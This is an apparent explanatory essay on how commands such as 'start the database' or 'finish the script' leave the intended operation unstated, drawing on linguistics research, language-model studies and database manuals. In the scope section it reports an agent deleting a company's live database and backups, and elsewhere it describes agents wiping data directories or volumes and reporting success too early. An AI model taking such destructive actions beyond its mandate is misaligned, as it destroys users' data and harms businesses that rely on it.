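# Implicit events in commands to coding and operations agents: what "start the database" or "close the ticket" asks for

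## What does a command such as "start the database" leave unsaid?

An implicit event is an activity that a sentence requires but does not name. Someone who says "I began the book" began reading it or writing it, and the listener works out which. Commands to software agents have similar gaps. Colleagues readily use "start the database", "finish the migration", "close the ticket" and "open the pull request", which sound complete, but each command fits several operations. An operation is the concrete change that the agent makes, such as creating a record or launching a program.

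| Command | Operations it could name |
|---|---|
| "Start the database" | Launch an installed database program so that it answers requests; create a new, empty database; begin designing one |
| "Finish the migration" | Write the rest of the instructions for the change; carry out the steps that have not run yet; check the result and switch off the old system |
| "Close the ticket" | Mark the record as closed; do the work that the record describes, then mark it as closed |
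| "Open the pull request" | Create a new proposal from finished code; bring an existing proposal up on the screen; reopen one that somebody closed |

A database is an organized store of data, and the word can also mean the program that manages the store. A migration is a change to a database's structure, or a move of data or a whole system from one place to another. Programmers also use the word for the file of instructions for such a change. A ticket is a record of a fault, a request or a task in a tracking system, with a status such as open or closed. A pull request is a proposal to merge code changes into a project's main copy, with a page where colleagues can read and comment on the changes.

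The listener here is an agent, a language model that acts on software by running commands and calling tools in a loop. In the loop that *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes, the model proposes a typed command, a file edit or a call to another program. The surrounding software, called the harness, runs it and returns the result, and the model proposes the next step until the turn is over. Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode all work this way. A coding agent mostly changes a project's files, while an operations agent acts on running systems, where it might restart a service or silence an alarm. The same product often does both jobs.

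Users can make an agent ask before every action, or let it run without asking. Asking is a weaker check than it sounds. Ji and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic, the maker of Claude Code, that the tool's users approve 93% of permission prompts. Most of those approvals may be right, but a person who approves nearly every prompt can easily miss that the agent took "start" to mean "create".

### "Begin the book"

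To begin is to begin doing something, and a book is not something one does. Pustejovsky, in *The Generative Lexicon* (1991), built an account of word meaning around sentences like this. In his example "John began a novel", the verb calls for an event and the noun supplies a thing, so the listener has to turn the thing into an event that involves it. Two candidates suggest themselves: John began to read the novel, or he began to write it. Pustejovsky called this logical metonymy. A verb that calls for an event takes an object noun, and the listener supplies the event. (Plain metonymy names a thing by way of something connected with it, as when "the kettle is boiling" means that the water is.)

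Other linguists call the phenomenon complement coercion, where the complement is the phrase that completes the verb. Zarcone, McRae and colleagues (2017), in *Complement Coercion*, treat the two names as equivalent. The clash between verb and noun distinguishes it from ordinary vagueness. Gu (2022), in *Measure More, Question More*, uses a pair of examples from earlier reading experiments. "The boy started the puzzle" needs an extra event, presumably solving, while "the boy started the fight" does not, because a fight is already an event.

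Context usually favors one candidate. Zarcone and colleagues point out that a customer who finishes a burger has eaten it, while a chef who finishes one has probably cooked it. "I started a new book" could mean reading or writing, but Elazar, Basmov and colleagues (2020) note in *The Extraordinary Failure of Complement Coercion Crowdsourcing* that "I started a new book I bought last week" makes reading more likely. Linguists disagree about how much of this comes from the meaning of the noun and how much from general knowledge of the world.

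Language models can supply at least some of the missing meaning. Bonial, Post and colleagues (2026), in *Linguistic Productivity in Large Language Models*, found that larger models interpret coerced phrases correctly, even ones with invented words. Their test used containers that stand for their contents, as in "I drank the bottle". That sentence has one obvious interpretation, but "finish the script" has at least two, since it could mean finish writing the script or finish running it. A reader of "John began a novel" can leave open whether John was reading or writing, but an agent told to finish a script has to choose an interpretation or ask.

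The word "coercion" came to linguistics from programming. In many programming languages, when a program adds a whole number to a decimal, the machine first converts the whole number to a decimal, because the two kinds of value do not otherwise combine. Programmers call this type coercion. *Temporal Ontology and Temporal Reference* (Moens and Steedman, 1988) borrowed the word by "a loose analogy with type-coercion in programming languages". Its example was "Sandra was hiccupping". A hiccup is over in an instant, but "was hiccupping" describes something in progress, so the listener turns the single hiccup into a series of hiccups that can be in progress. In 1991, Pustejovsky defined coercion, also in programming terms, as converting an argument to the type that a function expects, where a type error would otherwise result.

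The analogy is loose in a way that affects agents. A programming language fixes its conversions in advance, so the same two values always combine in the same way. English has no such rule to determine whether "start a novel" means to start reading it or to start writing it.

### Three sources of the gap

Commands to agents leave the operation open for three different reasons, and only one of them is logical metonymy in the strict sense.

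A command can leave an activity unsaid when an aspectual verb takes a thing as its object, as in "finish the script". An aspectual verb names the beginning, continuation or end of an activity. A script is a file of instructions for a computer, so the user may want the agent to finish writing it or to finish running it. Palmer, in *Lexical aspect in English* (2009), takes "begin", "start", "continue", "keep", "stop" and "finish" as the central aspectual verbs and notes that they all combine with an "-ing" form, as in "begin talking". He also separates "finish", which implies completion, from "stop", which can cut an activity off at any point, as when an agent kills a script halfway through.

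The strict definition assumes that aspectual verbs require events, which not everyone accepts. Cousins (2024), in *How to Begin?*, reviews a rival account by Piñango and Deo, who point to sentences such as "this little sign begins the hiking trail". That sentence describes no event, since the sign is just the first part of the trail. Cousins grants the observation but finds that the verbs still behave differently with events and things. "Lia began the fight" allows "the fight began", but "Lia began the book" does not allow "the book began". This difference can be used to test whether a noun already names an event.

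A command can also leave unsaid which sense of the verb is meant. "Start" can mean to begin an activity or to set a machine going. Palmer supports this distinction by noting that "the mechanic started the engine" is good English but "the mechanic began the engine" is not. If "start" here meant "begin some activity with", both sentences should be equally good. The mechanic's "start" instead takes the engine as its direct object, with no event missing. "Start" can also mean "found". Elazar and colleagues give "I started a new company" as a sentence that looks like coercion but isn't, since a company is something one can found. The vocabulary list *Start something* puts "start" and "open" together among the words for setting up an organization, and lists "start" again with "activate".

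Palmer also contrasts a player who starts a match, and then plays in it, with a referee who only sets it going. When a user tells an agent to start the data import, the agent could copy the records itself, like the player, or trigger a program that copies them, like the referee.

"Open" is harder to classify because it means "create" in one entry of the table above and "display" in the next, which looks like two senses of one verb. *Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (2026) instead treats "open a book" (begin reading it) and "open a trail" (create it by clearing the ground) as complement coercion. On that analysis, the noun supplies the implied event, based on what a book is for or how a trail comes into being. The same might be true of "open a pull request", since people both create and read pull requests.

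"Open" does not fit Palmer's "-ing" pattern. One can begin reading a pull request or finish reading it, but one cannot "open reading" it. VerbNet, a catalog that groups English verbs by their behavior, includes "start" and "finish" in its class *begin-55.1*, but not "open" or "close". *The Imperfective Paradox in Large Language Models* (2026) lists "open" and "close" as change-of-state verbs, along with "unlock", "install" and "delete". This evidence makes "open" a poor example of an aspectual verb, but it doesn't refute the coercion analysis of "open a book".

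The ambiguity can also come from the noun. "Migration" can mean the activity of moving or restructuring data, or the file that contains the instructions for it. "Build" and "deployment" are also process-or-product nouns. A build can be in progress, or it can be stored in a folder. Cousins's test separates the two readings. In "The migration began at noon", "migration" must mean the activity, because a file cannot begin at noon. If the user means the activity, "finish the migration" already names the event that "finish" requires, so there is no metonymy. If the user means the file, the command works exactly like "finish the script", and the agent has to choose between writing the file and running it.

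People often disagree about whether a sentence leaves out an event. Elazar and colleagues gave 200 sentences containing "start", "begin", "continue" or "finish" to paid online workers, two per sentence, and asked them to fill in the missing event or say that there was none. Agreement on whether an event was missing was 0.18 on Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers then had three workers compare each sentence with a version that spelled out the event. Agreement over 76 such pairs rose only to 0.24, while earlier projects using this method had reached 0.61 to 0.7.

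Two workers disagreed about a sentence saying that the clothing chain Old Navy "began a second rebranding". One supplied an implied event, advertising or promoting, and the other supplied none. By the strict definition the second worker was right, because a rebranding is already an event, just as a migration is. Three workers gave three different answers for a sentence in which a young man "finished his case", which could mean that he finished pleading a case in court or packing a bag. The researchers suspect that a reader who has settled on one interpretation finds it hard to imagine another.

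The workers saw single sentences without the context a colleague would have, so everyday misunderstanding is surely rarer than these figures suggest. But the researchers labeled some of the pairs themselves and agreed no better than the workers did. If readers do settle on one interpretation, a user can give an ambiguous command without noticing the ambiguity, and asking people to be clearer will help only to a limited extent.

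### Where the four commands belong

"Start the database" is ambiguous mainly because "start" has several senses. Launching the program is the sense in "start an engine", and creating a new database is close to the sense in "start a company". Neither leaves an event unsaid. Only the third reading, in which someone starts designing or building the database, does so, which makes it logical metonymy. If we replace "start" with "begin", as Palmer does, "begin the database" can just about mean to begin building one, but it cannot mean to launch it.

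"Finish the migration" is unclear because "migration" can mean a file or an activity. If it means the file, the command is a logical metonymy. Even if it means the activity, the command does not list the remaining steps, and engineers may disagree about whether switching off the old system is one of them.

"Open the pull request" depends on the senses of "open", with the reservation that a coercion analysis of the verb exists.

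"Close the ticket" fits the scheme least well. "Close" is a change-of-state verb and a ticket is a record with a status, so the command has a complete literal meaning, which is to change the status to closed. It doesn't specify whether the user also wants the work done. Moens and Steedman analyze reaching the top of a mountain into a preparatory process (the climb), a culmination (the arrival) and a state that follows (being at the top). With a ticket, repairing the fault is the preparation and changing the status is the culmination, which is the part the verb names. A user who fixed the fault this morning wants only the status change, but one who has just assigned the ticket to the agent probably wants the repair as well. In that case the repair is an implicit event in the broad sense, although the command contains no aspectual verb that requires it.

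### Operation, target and scope

A user can be clear about the operation and still leave the agent guessing about its target or scope. Ji and colleagues call an instruction underspecified when it leaves the correct operation, object or scope unstated. By "object" they mean the target, the particular thing the agent operates on.

Suppose a project contains exactly one migration file, half written. The target of "finish the migration" is then clear but the operation is not, because the user may want the agent to write the rest and stop there, or to write it and run it. With "delete the old one", the agent knows to delete something but may not know what, since several branches or settings files may be old. Ji and colleagues give phrases such as "the old one" and "the stale config" as examples of references with more than one candidate.

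To illustrate scope, meaning how far an action may reach, they describe a 2026 incident at the company PocketOS. An agent was reportedly working on a task in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system. The instruction didn't restrict the agent to staging, and the agent deleted the company's live database along with backups, which disrupted the car-rental businesses that relied on the system. This could also be called an error of target, since the agent's task concerned a different environment from the database it deleted. Errors of target and scope are often hard to tell apart after a failure.

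Ji and colleagues built UnderSpecBench to test this distinction. It rewords 69 operations tasks into 2,208 prompts without changing the system or the correct action. The prompts vary in how clearly they state the intended action, how uniquely they identify the object and how much damage a mistake could do. Varying the clarity of the action only partly tests how agents handle implicit events, because the vaguer prompts remove context and add signs of a live system. They therefore test the agent's judgment about whether to act now at least as much as its understanding of which operation the user meant.

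The intended operation sometimes determines what the agent needs to find out about the target. If "open the pull request" means "create one", no pull request exists yet, and the agent needs to know which code changes to include. If it means "display one", the agent has to find the one the user has in mind, and a busy project may have dozens.

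## Where does the unstated event come from?

Someone who hears "she finished the script" usually has some idea of what she did to it. Linguists disagree about where that idea comes from. Pustejovsky located it in the noun, since knowing the word "script" is partly knowing what scripts are for and how they come about. Others locate it in the listener's knowledge of typical events and of the situation. On a third view, there is no missing event, and "finish" only picks out the end of something ordered. An agent that follows the first view would look for the operation in the words of the command. Under the other two, it would look to the conversation or the work already done.

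### What a thing is for and how it comes into being

In Pustejovsky's theory, a noun's entry in the mental dictionary holds several kinds of information about the thing it names. The purpose role (telic quale) records what the thing is for, and the origin role (agentive quale) records how it comes into being. *A Probabilistic Account of Logical Metonymy* (Lapata and Lascarides, 2003) summarizes the theory with the examples of "book", which has reading as its purpose and writing as its origin, and "cigarette", which has smoking as its purpose and rolling as its origin. When "finish" is followed by a noun that names a thing, the listener takes one of these events from the noun's entry and understands "finish" as applying to it.

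Software nouns fit the scheme easily:

| Noun | Purpose | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Book | Reading | Writing |
| Tunnel | Passing through | Building |
| Script | Running | Writing |
| Search index | Looking things up | Building |
| Pull request | Reviewing and merging | Submitting finished code |

Both roles give a sensible reading of "finish the script", but with other nouns only one does. Lapata and Lascarides note that "begin the tunnel" can mean to begin building it but hardly ever to begin going through it. Similarly, an engineer who says "finish the index" means to finish building the index, a structure that lets a database find records quickly. The verb can also change the reading when the noun and its roles stay the same. "Begin the house" suggests building it, while "enjoy the house" suggests living in it.

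The roles supply candidate events, but something else has to determine which one is meant. Lapata and Lascarides object that the theory doesn't rank its candidates and tacitly gives each noun a single purpose. Their counterexample is "fast scientist", which could mean one who runs experiments quickly or one who publishes quickly. The intended event may also be missing from the candidates. A user who says "finish the script" may want the agent to finish reviewing or fixing it, and neither is what a script is for or how it is first created.

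Researchers also disagree about where the conversion happens. Copestake and Briscoe place it inside the verb, partly because of sentences like "John picked up and finished his beer". If "finished" had turned the beer into an event, John could not also have picked it up. The same reasoning applies to "copy and finish the script", where one file is the object of both verbs. The missing event changes what the agent does to the file, but the target is the same.

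### "Open" a door, a book and a pull request

Pustejovsky's *Toward a Functional Geometric Algebra for Natural Language Semantics* (April 2026) applies the roles to "open". It gives the verb a core meaning close to "make accessible" and lets the object determine the kind of event. Being open or closed is part of what a door is, so opening one is simply a change of state. "Open a book" draws on the book's purpose, and "open a trail" on the trail's origin. Opening a window changes its state and also serves a purpose, letting in air.

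The most obvious reading of "open the file" is like "open the book". People keep files to read and edit them, so the agent should display the file. But a file is also like a door, because an operating system treats it as open while some program has access to it. Opening a file can also create it, as opening a trail does. In many programming languages, a program that opens a file for writing creates it if it doesn't exist and empties it if it does. An agent that interpreted "open the file" this way could erase the text the user wanted to see.

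A pull request has a status, a purpose and an origin, which correspond to the reopening, displaying and creating senses of "open the pull request". The analysis explains well why the phrase is ambiguous, but not which sense an agent should prefer. Even Pustejovsky's examples depend on context more than his list suggests. A park that "opens a trail" may have cleared a new one or just unlocked the gate to an old one.

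The 2026 account also makes coercion less of a special case. In 1991 Pustejovsky described it as a conversion that prevents a type error. He now holds that most verbs apply to only part of what their object names: "wipe the table" concerns the table's surface, and "tie your shoe" concerns the laces. Only a few verbs, such as "exist" and "disappear", apply to the whole object. If he is right, most commands leave something about the object unstated, and the missing event in "finish the script" is an extreme case. Even with "back up the laptop", the agent has to work out that it should copy the files.

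### Knowledge of words or knowledge of things

In 1998 the philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore argued against rich word entries. In their view, the meaning of "book" is just what the word refers to, and the fact that people read books is a fact about books that doesn't belong in a dictionary entry. The objection has some force with software. A new employee can know which file "the deploy script" refers to without knowing what the script does, and it would be strange to say they don't understand the phrase.

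If the noun doesn't supply the event, the sentence may contain a silent verb. Elazar and colleagues describe this proposal, which comes from de Almeida and Dwivedi, among others. "John began the book" would then mean roughly that John began doing something with the book, and the listener would infer the activity from context.

Pustejovsky replied to Fodor and Lepore in the same year, arguing that if words have no internal structure, nothing explains the regular ways their meanings shift between combinations. Evidence for this regularity comes from "John enjoyed the dictionary" and "John began the bridge", which Lapata and Lascarides mark as odd. Everyone knows what dictionaries and bridges are for, so both sentences should sound fine if listeners only had to reason from an object's purpose. Lapata and Lascarides attribute the oddness of the first to a convention that "enjoy" needs an event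 that lasts a while, and looking up a word takes only a moment.

That is good evidence for conventions, but not necessarily for purposes stored in nouns, because the convention about "enjoy" belongs to the verb. Context can also make some of the odd sentences acceptable. "John enjoyed the highway" is strange alone, but not after Lapata and Lascarides tell us that John drives two highways to work and that the traffic on one of them frustrates him.

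Whether knowing that people run scripts counts as knowing the word matters little for the design of agents, because a language model learns about words and about the world from the same text. The evidence about conventions matters more, because it means that an agent can't work out every command from the purpose of the object. "Begin the server" is odd English even when the server's purpose is obvious, so an agent that receives it should consider that the user may have meant something else.

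### Typical events and the situation

Lascarides and Copestake proposed in 1998 that words supply default interpretations, which context can override. A "fast programmer" is by default one who programs fast. But suppose an office has held a sports day, one of the programmers is a good athlete, and "the fast programmer came first in the 100m". Now the phrase means the programmer who runs fast, and no dictionary entry for "programmer" will include running.

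Lapata and Lascarides show the same effect with "finish". "John finished three cigarettes" means that he smoked them if it explains why the room is full of smoke, but that he made them if someone has just asked who is making the cigarettes for tomorrow's party. Commands work like this too. A user who writes "The cleanup stopped halfway last night. Finish the script" wants the agent to run the script. If the first sentence had been "I only got halfway through writing the cleanup", the user would want the agent to write the rest of it.

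Zarcone and her colleagues give knowledge of events a larger role. On their account, people know which participants typically go together in which activities, and they use each word as a cue as soon as they read it. "Author" and "book" together suggest writing before the reader reaches a verb. They tested this in German, where the verb can come after its object, by measuring how long people took to read an aspectual verb when they had already read the subject and object. Reading times depended jointly on whether the object was a thing or an event and on how typical the pairing of subject and object was. So the mismatch between verb and noun does affect reading, but general knowledge affects it at the same time.

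The subject of a sentence can change which unstated event people infer. Lapata and Lascarides report completions that McElree and colleagues collected for an experiment published in 2001. Of 28 people, 13 supplied "writing" for "the writer finished the novel", while 18 of 22 supplied "reading" for "the teenager finished the novel".

The subject of a sentence is a weaker cue to the unstated event when the sentence is a command. The unspoken subject of "finish the script" is the agent, and the same agent may both write and run scripts. The cue is more informative when the agent has a narrower role. If a company deploys an agent only to run maintenance jobs, "finish the script" probably doesn't mean it should write code. The role of the person giving the command is less helpful, because developers and operators can both ask for a script to be run.

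Sometimes the unstated event comes almost entirely from the situation. In *Remodelling complement coercion interpretation* (2022), Gietz and Beekhuizen gave people a sentence in which a woman "finished his back" and then moved a sheet to do his legs. Eleven of the 20 people who answered supplied "massaging". Massage is neither the purpose nor the origin of a back, so this is strong evidence against taking the event from the noun alone. "Finish the script" in the middle of a code review is a similar case.

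### Calculating the likeliest event

The knowledge-based accounts are vague until somebody says how much each cue counts. Lapata and Lascarides offered a simple way to calculate it from text. Their model scores each candidate event *e* by how likely it is to occur together with the verb *v* and the object *o*:

P(e, o, v) = P(e) × P(v given e) × P(o given e, v)

The last factor requires counts of complete phrases such as "finish writing the script", which are scarce because people leave out an event when it is obvious. In the British National Corpus, a collection of 100 million words, the researchers found only four sentences in which somebody began to do something with coffee. Two were about pouring it, one about serving it, one about dispensing it, and none about drinking it. A program that counted only explicit phrases would interpret "begin the coffee" as "begin pouring the coffee".

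They therefore assumed that the object depends on the event and not on the aspectual verb. People write scripts about as readily whether or not the sentence also says that they finished. This leaves three factors that are easy to count:

P(e) × P(o given e) × P(v given e)

P(e) is how common the event verb is. P(o given e) is how often that verb has "script" as its object. P(v given e) is how often that verb follows "finish", as in "finish writing". The model outputs the event with the highest product of these three probabilities.

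Suppose a development team and an operations team each have a message archive containing 100,000 verbs. All the counts below are invented.

| Archive | Event | All uses | With "script" as object | After "finish" | Share of total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | Write | 4,000 | 400 | 200 | 77% |
| Development | Run | 10,000 | 500 | 100 | 19% |
| Development | Read | 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 4% |
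| Operations | Write | 2,000 | 100 | 40 | 5% |
| Operations | Run | 20,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 93% |
| Operations | Read | 5,000 | 100 | 50 | 2% |

For "write" in the development archive, P(e) is 4,000 out of 100,000, or 0.04. P(o given e) is 400 out of 4,000, or 0.10, and P(v given e) is 200 out of 4,000, or 0.05. The product is 0.0002, compared with 0.00005 for "run" and 0.00001 for "read", so "write" accounts for 77% of the total. In the operations archive, the products are 0.0004 for "run" and 0.00002 for "write".

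The command and the formula are the same in both cases, but the answers differ because the two teams talk about scripts differently. Even the developers mention running scripts more often than writing them (500 times against 400), so a model that used only the noun would give "run" for both teams. The formula gives "write" for the developers because "finish writing" is much more common in their archive than "finish running".

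Lapata and Lascarides tested whether the verb makes this much difference. They paired 12 verbs with five nouns each and used the model to propose events for the 60 combinations and score how likely each event was. For each combination they picked one event with a high score, one with a middling score and one with a low score. Sixty native speakers then rated how well sentences stating these events paraphrased the originals. The model's scores correlated with the average ratings at 0.64, where 1 would be perfect agreement. A version that used only the noun reached 0.42. People's ratings correlated with one another at about 0.74, so the full model came close to a typical person.

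They also built a version that accounts for how often the subject performs the event. It ranks writing higher when an author starts a book and reading higher when a student does. On the completions from McElree and colleagues, adding the subject raised the correlation from 0.22 to 0.42. The fit is still modest, but this test was much harder because people had come up with the verbs themselves.

In software, the subject also matters because engineers often write "the script finished running", where the script does the running. The basic model would count this as evidence that "finish the script" means "finish running the script", although the sentence doesn't describe a person finishing anything. The model doesn't use the rest of the conversation, so it would give the same answer to both questions about John's cigarettes. It also has no information about the particular script. If the file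 breaks off in the middle of a line, "finish the script" probably means "finish writing the script", even when the request comes from the operations team.

### An end without a hidden event

Piñango and Deo question whether the listener needs to find an event at all. On their account, which Gietz and Beekhuizen summarize, an aspectual verb applies to anything that has an ordered dimension, and "finish" picks out the end of that dimension. The order may be in time, as when someone begins a book, or in space, as when a sign begins a hiking trail. The listener has to find the relevant ordering, but a specific verb such as "read" or "write" is optional.

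Some commands to agents fit this account very well. Suppose an agent working through a list of 20 servers has updated 12 of them and is told to "finish the list". The list has an order, the agent has reached a point in it, and finishing means getting to the end. The unstated event is the updating that the agent has been doing so far, so there is no need to search a dictionary entry for the purpose of lists.

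"Finish the script" is harder because a programmer writes the lines in roughly the same order as the computer runs them, from first to last. Reaching the end could therefore mean writing the last line or running it. Piñango and Deo's account describes the meaning of "finish" better, but it leaves that choice to context, so the agent still has to decide between writing and running.

The account predicts that people often understand such sentences without having any particular verb in mind. The other accounts don't predict this as naturally.

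### What people supply

McElree and colleagues found in 2001 that people take longer to read "Mary finished the cigarette" than "Mary finished smoking the cigarette". This delay is compatible with both accounts. The natural explanation is that readers are working out the missing verb, which would favor a hidden event, but Piñango and Deo can attribute the delay to the search for an ordering. Frisson and McElree found in 2008 that the delay was not any longer for sentences whose missing verb people disagreed about. One might have expected a longer delay for these sentences if readers were choosing between specific verbs.

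Gietz and Beekhuizen suspected that the sentences in such experiments were too neat, because researchers had written them to have one obvious completion. They took 300 sentences from a large corpus of American English, each with "begin", "start", "end", "finish" or "complete" and an object that names a thing. About 19 people saw each sentence with a gap after the verb, which they could fill or leave empty if nothing seemed to fit.

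For 138 of the sentences, or 46%, the most common response was to leave the gap empty. In the other 162, the most common verb got a median of 55% of the responses. Similar objects could get different results. When an artist "began a second mural", nine of 15 people supplied "painting" and only one left a blank. When another artist "began the painting with a very light sketch", 12 of 19 left a blank, presumably because the sentence is about how he began and a verb would add nothing.

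The procedure probably encouraged some blanks, because the instructions told people to move on if no verb came to mind after a few seconds. Style may also explain some blanks, since "finishing installing the roof rails" is clumsy. The researchers accept this but point out that people readily supplied "eating" in a sentence about two girls finishing their grapes, even though "finishing eating" is just as clumsy.

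People often disagreed on the verb but agreed on the general kind of event. For the sentence "You have just completed your textured picture", four of 15 people supplied "painting", three "editing", and others "making", "designing", "printing" or "rendering". Eleven of the 15 responses were verbs of creation. Gietz and Beekhuizen conclude that readers often settle on a broad sense, such as creating or consuming, and produce a specific verb only because an experimenter asks for one.

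This suggests another explanation for the low agreement that Elazar and colleagues found among paid workers in 2020. Their first measure counted a worker who wrote "pursuing" in "he had finished his studies" as disagreeing completely with one who left a blank, though both surely understood the sentence the same way. Elazar and colleagues suspected that readers get locked into one interpretation, but Gietz and Beekhuizen think that many readers did not need a specific event.

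The two explanations are probably each right for different sentences. In the 2020 study, two of three workers took "I would like to finish this movie sometime in this year!" to imply finishing *watching* it. The third said this contradicts the original, perhaps because they imagined a film-maker saying it. Watching a film and making one are different activities, not two ways of describing one broad sense.

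An agent can tolerate vagueness about what to call an event much better than vagueness about which event the user means. If a user says "finish the script", the agent needs to know whether the user wants it written or run. If the user wants it written, it hardly matters whether they would call this writing, editing or completing. A reader can leave the event unspecified, but an agent has to choose a command or ask.

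### What language models supply

Gietz and Beekhuizen also gave their sentences to several programs, including BERT, a 2018 language model that predicts missing words from the whole sentence. BERT chose the same verb as people 73% of the time when they largely agreed on one, and 43% of the time when they agreed less. A simpler program, which picked the verb most often found with the object, matched them 44% and 32% of the time. It supplied "take" both for a man who "finished a piece of stewed rabbit" and for a musician who "finishes the piece, lowering the bow". BERT used the rest of the sentence, as people did, and correctly supplied "eat" and "play".

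A newer study, *Compositionality and Event Retrieval in Complement Coercion* (Radaelli, Chersoni and colleagues, 2025), had less encouraging results. It tested 17 models on Norwegian sentences. The models read a sentence such as "Kim began the book" and then completed "What Kim began to do was to ...". Ninety objects, four aspectual verbs and three grammatical constructions gave 1,080 items. The best model, NorLlama-3B, ranked an acceptable verb first 67% of the time. A baseline that used only the association between verbs and objects in a Norwegian corpus scored 47%, and only six of the 17 models beat it.

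The researchers scored generously, accepting any verb for an activity with a natural end point, even "eat" for a book, because the Kim in the sentence might be a goat. NorLlama-3B produced only 68 different verbs in 5,400 predictions, and five of them ("make", "put", "take", "get" and "give") accounted for about two-thirds of the predictions. Since "make" counts as correct for almost any object, a model can score well here without interpreting much of the sentence.

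The models also made little use of grammar. Norwegian speakers can put a preposition between the verb and the object, and an earlier corpus study by Radaelli and Baggio found that one such preposition, *på*, tends to go with creating the object rather than using it. The English phrase "start on the script" similarly suggests writing the script. The choice of preposition made little difference to how well NorLlama-3B did.

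These results are weak evidence about the models behind current agents. The largest model in the study had 7 billion parameters, the construction is rare in Norwegian, and the sentences gave no context, so even a person could only guess what Kim began to do with the book. The only result that might carry over is that verbs of beginning were easier than verbs of continuing and finishing. NorLlama-3B scored between 71% and 83% with "begin" and "start", and between 46% and 69% with "continue" and "finish". Testing agents for the same difficulty would be worthwhile.

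In June 2026, Bonial and colleagues published a test of larger and more recent models, using sentences such as "I drank the bottle", where the container stands for its contents. But these sentences have no missing event, because "drank" already names it. The models had to choose between a sentence of this kind and one with the reverse shift, such as "Mary broke the wine", where the contents stand for the container. With familiar words, they preferred the first kind between 66% and 99% of the time.

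The researchers then invented nouns so that the models could not rely on phrases they had seen before. For example, four sentences established that a "glempkit" was a container that somebody rinsed, corked and put on the stove, and in the fifth he sipped it. Two human annotators preferred the container sentences in 94% of cases. The models ranged from 49%, which is no better than chance, to 85% for Qwen3-32B, with GPT-5.4 at 75%. So the better models can learn what kind of thing a new word names and then adjust its meaning to fit a verb. An agent needs a similar ability when a team has its own nickname for its deployment tool, but it would also need to know whether "finish" means finish building the tool or finish running it.

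Bonial and colleagues also found that people avoid some word combinations because they never hear them, and extend this caution to new words, but even the largest models did not. A model that easily interprets unusual phrases but doesn't detect that they are unusual might carry out "begin the server" where a colleague would ask what the user meant. This is a conjecture, because the experiments measured which sentences the models preferred, not what they would do.

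None of these experiments used commands to software, and some of the methods excluded the most relevant words. Gietz and Beekhuizen removed every object ending in "-ion" because such nouns usually name events. This rule excludes "migration", "installation" and "configuration". They also removed uses of "start" with vehicles and engines, where its sense is closest to that in "start the database". The remaining sentences were mostly about books, meals and works of art. They described what somebody had done, and nobody had to act on them.

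## Which operations do "start the database" and "finish the migration" name?

Database software has separate commands for launching, creating and completing things. The manuals make clear which operations an agent has to choose between, although they use the same English words for different operations.

### Launching a server and creating a database

Three PostgreSQL commands could each carry out "start the database". `pg_ctl start` launches a server, the program that answers requests for data (PostgreSQL's *pg_ctl* manual). `initdb` creates a cluster, which consists of the directories for the data and a few initial databases (*initdb* manual). One server manages the whole cluster. `createdb` adds a single database to a cluster and works only while the server is running (*createdb* manual).

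On a fresh machine, an agent would need all three, in the order `initdb`, `pg_ctl start`, `createdb`. A user who has just rebooted a laptop needs only `pg_ctl start`. A user who wants an empty database for a new report, on a server that has been up for months, needs only `createdb`. The word "new" does little to distinguish these cases. The PostgreSQL manual describes `pg_ctl start` as launching "a new server", but only the running program is new, and it may be using data that is years old.

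Choosing the wrong command usually does no harm by itself. One user reported to PostgreSQL that `pg_ctl start` failed on a directory without a cluster, with the error that it "is not a database cluster directory". `initdb` also stops with an error if its directory already contains files.

The greater danger is that an agent that has mistaken "start" for "create" could follow the `initdb` error message in PostgreSQL's *BUG #17191*. The instruction there for anyone who wants a new database system is to "either remove or empty the directory" or to choose a different one. That is sound advice for creating a database, but in this case emptying the directory would delete the data that the user wanted to bring back online.

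Running `pg_ctl status` can distinguish some of these cases without changing anything. If a server is running, the command prints the server's process ID. It returns code 3 if the server is not running and code 4 if it has no accessible data directory. Code 3 suggests that the user wants to launch a stopped server. Code 4 is only weak evidence that somebody needs to create a database, because the agent may be looking in the wrong place.

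A slow launch can also mislead an agent. By default, `pg_ctl start` waits up to 60 seconds for the server to accept connections. If the server isn't ready by then, the command exits with an error code, but the launch may continue in the background and succeed. An agent that takes the error to mean the database is broken might start rebuilding it, when it would have been ready a minute later.

### When the same command launches and creates

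Docker runs programs in containers, isolated environments with their own files. The Docker manual distinguishes `docker run`, which creates a container and starts it, from `docker start`, which restarts a stopped container with its earlier changes intact. The distinction disappears in ordinary prose. For example, a Docker article about PostgreSQL introduces a `docker run` command with the words "start a new Postgres instance".

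Docker's *PostgreSQL specific guide* shows how a database server can restart without its data. In its example, a database called `testdb` is created in a container that Docker is set to delete when it stops. After the container is stopped, running the same `docker run` command again brings the server up normally, but `testdb` is gone. An agent that checked only whether the server was answering would report success.

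Attaching a volume, a storage area that outlasts the container, lets `testdb` survive the same test. The same `docker run` command can then either create a database or start an existing one, depending on what the volume contains. If PostgreSQL's data directory is empty, the container runs `initdb` and any setup scripts before it starts the server; otherwise, it starts the server immediately. Docker also creates a missing volume automatically, so an agent that misspells the volume's name gets an empty database and no error.

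Suppose a developer adds a table to a setup script and says "start the database", expecting the new table to appear. If the database already exists, the container skips the script. The agent could run the script by hand, or delete the volume and let Docker rebuild the database. Deleting the volume destroys whatever the database contained, which may be fine for throwaway test data. Many developers would call the whole procedure "starting" the database.

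### Stopped databases in the cloud

Customers of Amazon RDS, the database hosting service of Amazon Web Services (AWS), commonly stop databases to save money. AWS's *Starting an Amazon RDS DB instance that was previously stopped* explains that a restarted database keeps its identifier, network address and settings, so programs can connect to it as before. Creating a database is a separate operation. AWS's *create-db-instance* manual lists three required inputs for it: a name, a class of machine and an engine (the database software to install).

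"Start the database" includes none of these details, which suggests that the user means an existing database. The user could still mean a new one, since a settings file in the project may already specify the machine and the engine.

Starting an RDS database can take minutes to hours. The service has to set up a virtual machine, attach the storage and run a recovery procedure, even if the last shutdown was normal. So even the launching operation creates a virtual machine, although the user's data stays the same. An agent that gave up waiting and created a second database would leave the user with an empty database and an additional bill. The correct operation also costs money, because AWS charges for at least ten minutes whenever a database starts.

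Sometimes the agent correctly tries to start the database but gets an error because it uses the wrong command. AWS's *StartDBInstance* manual says this command doesn't apply to databases on Aurora, Amazon's own engine, which need `StartDBCluster`. The error doesn't show whether the database exists.

### Oracle's stages

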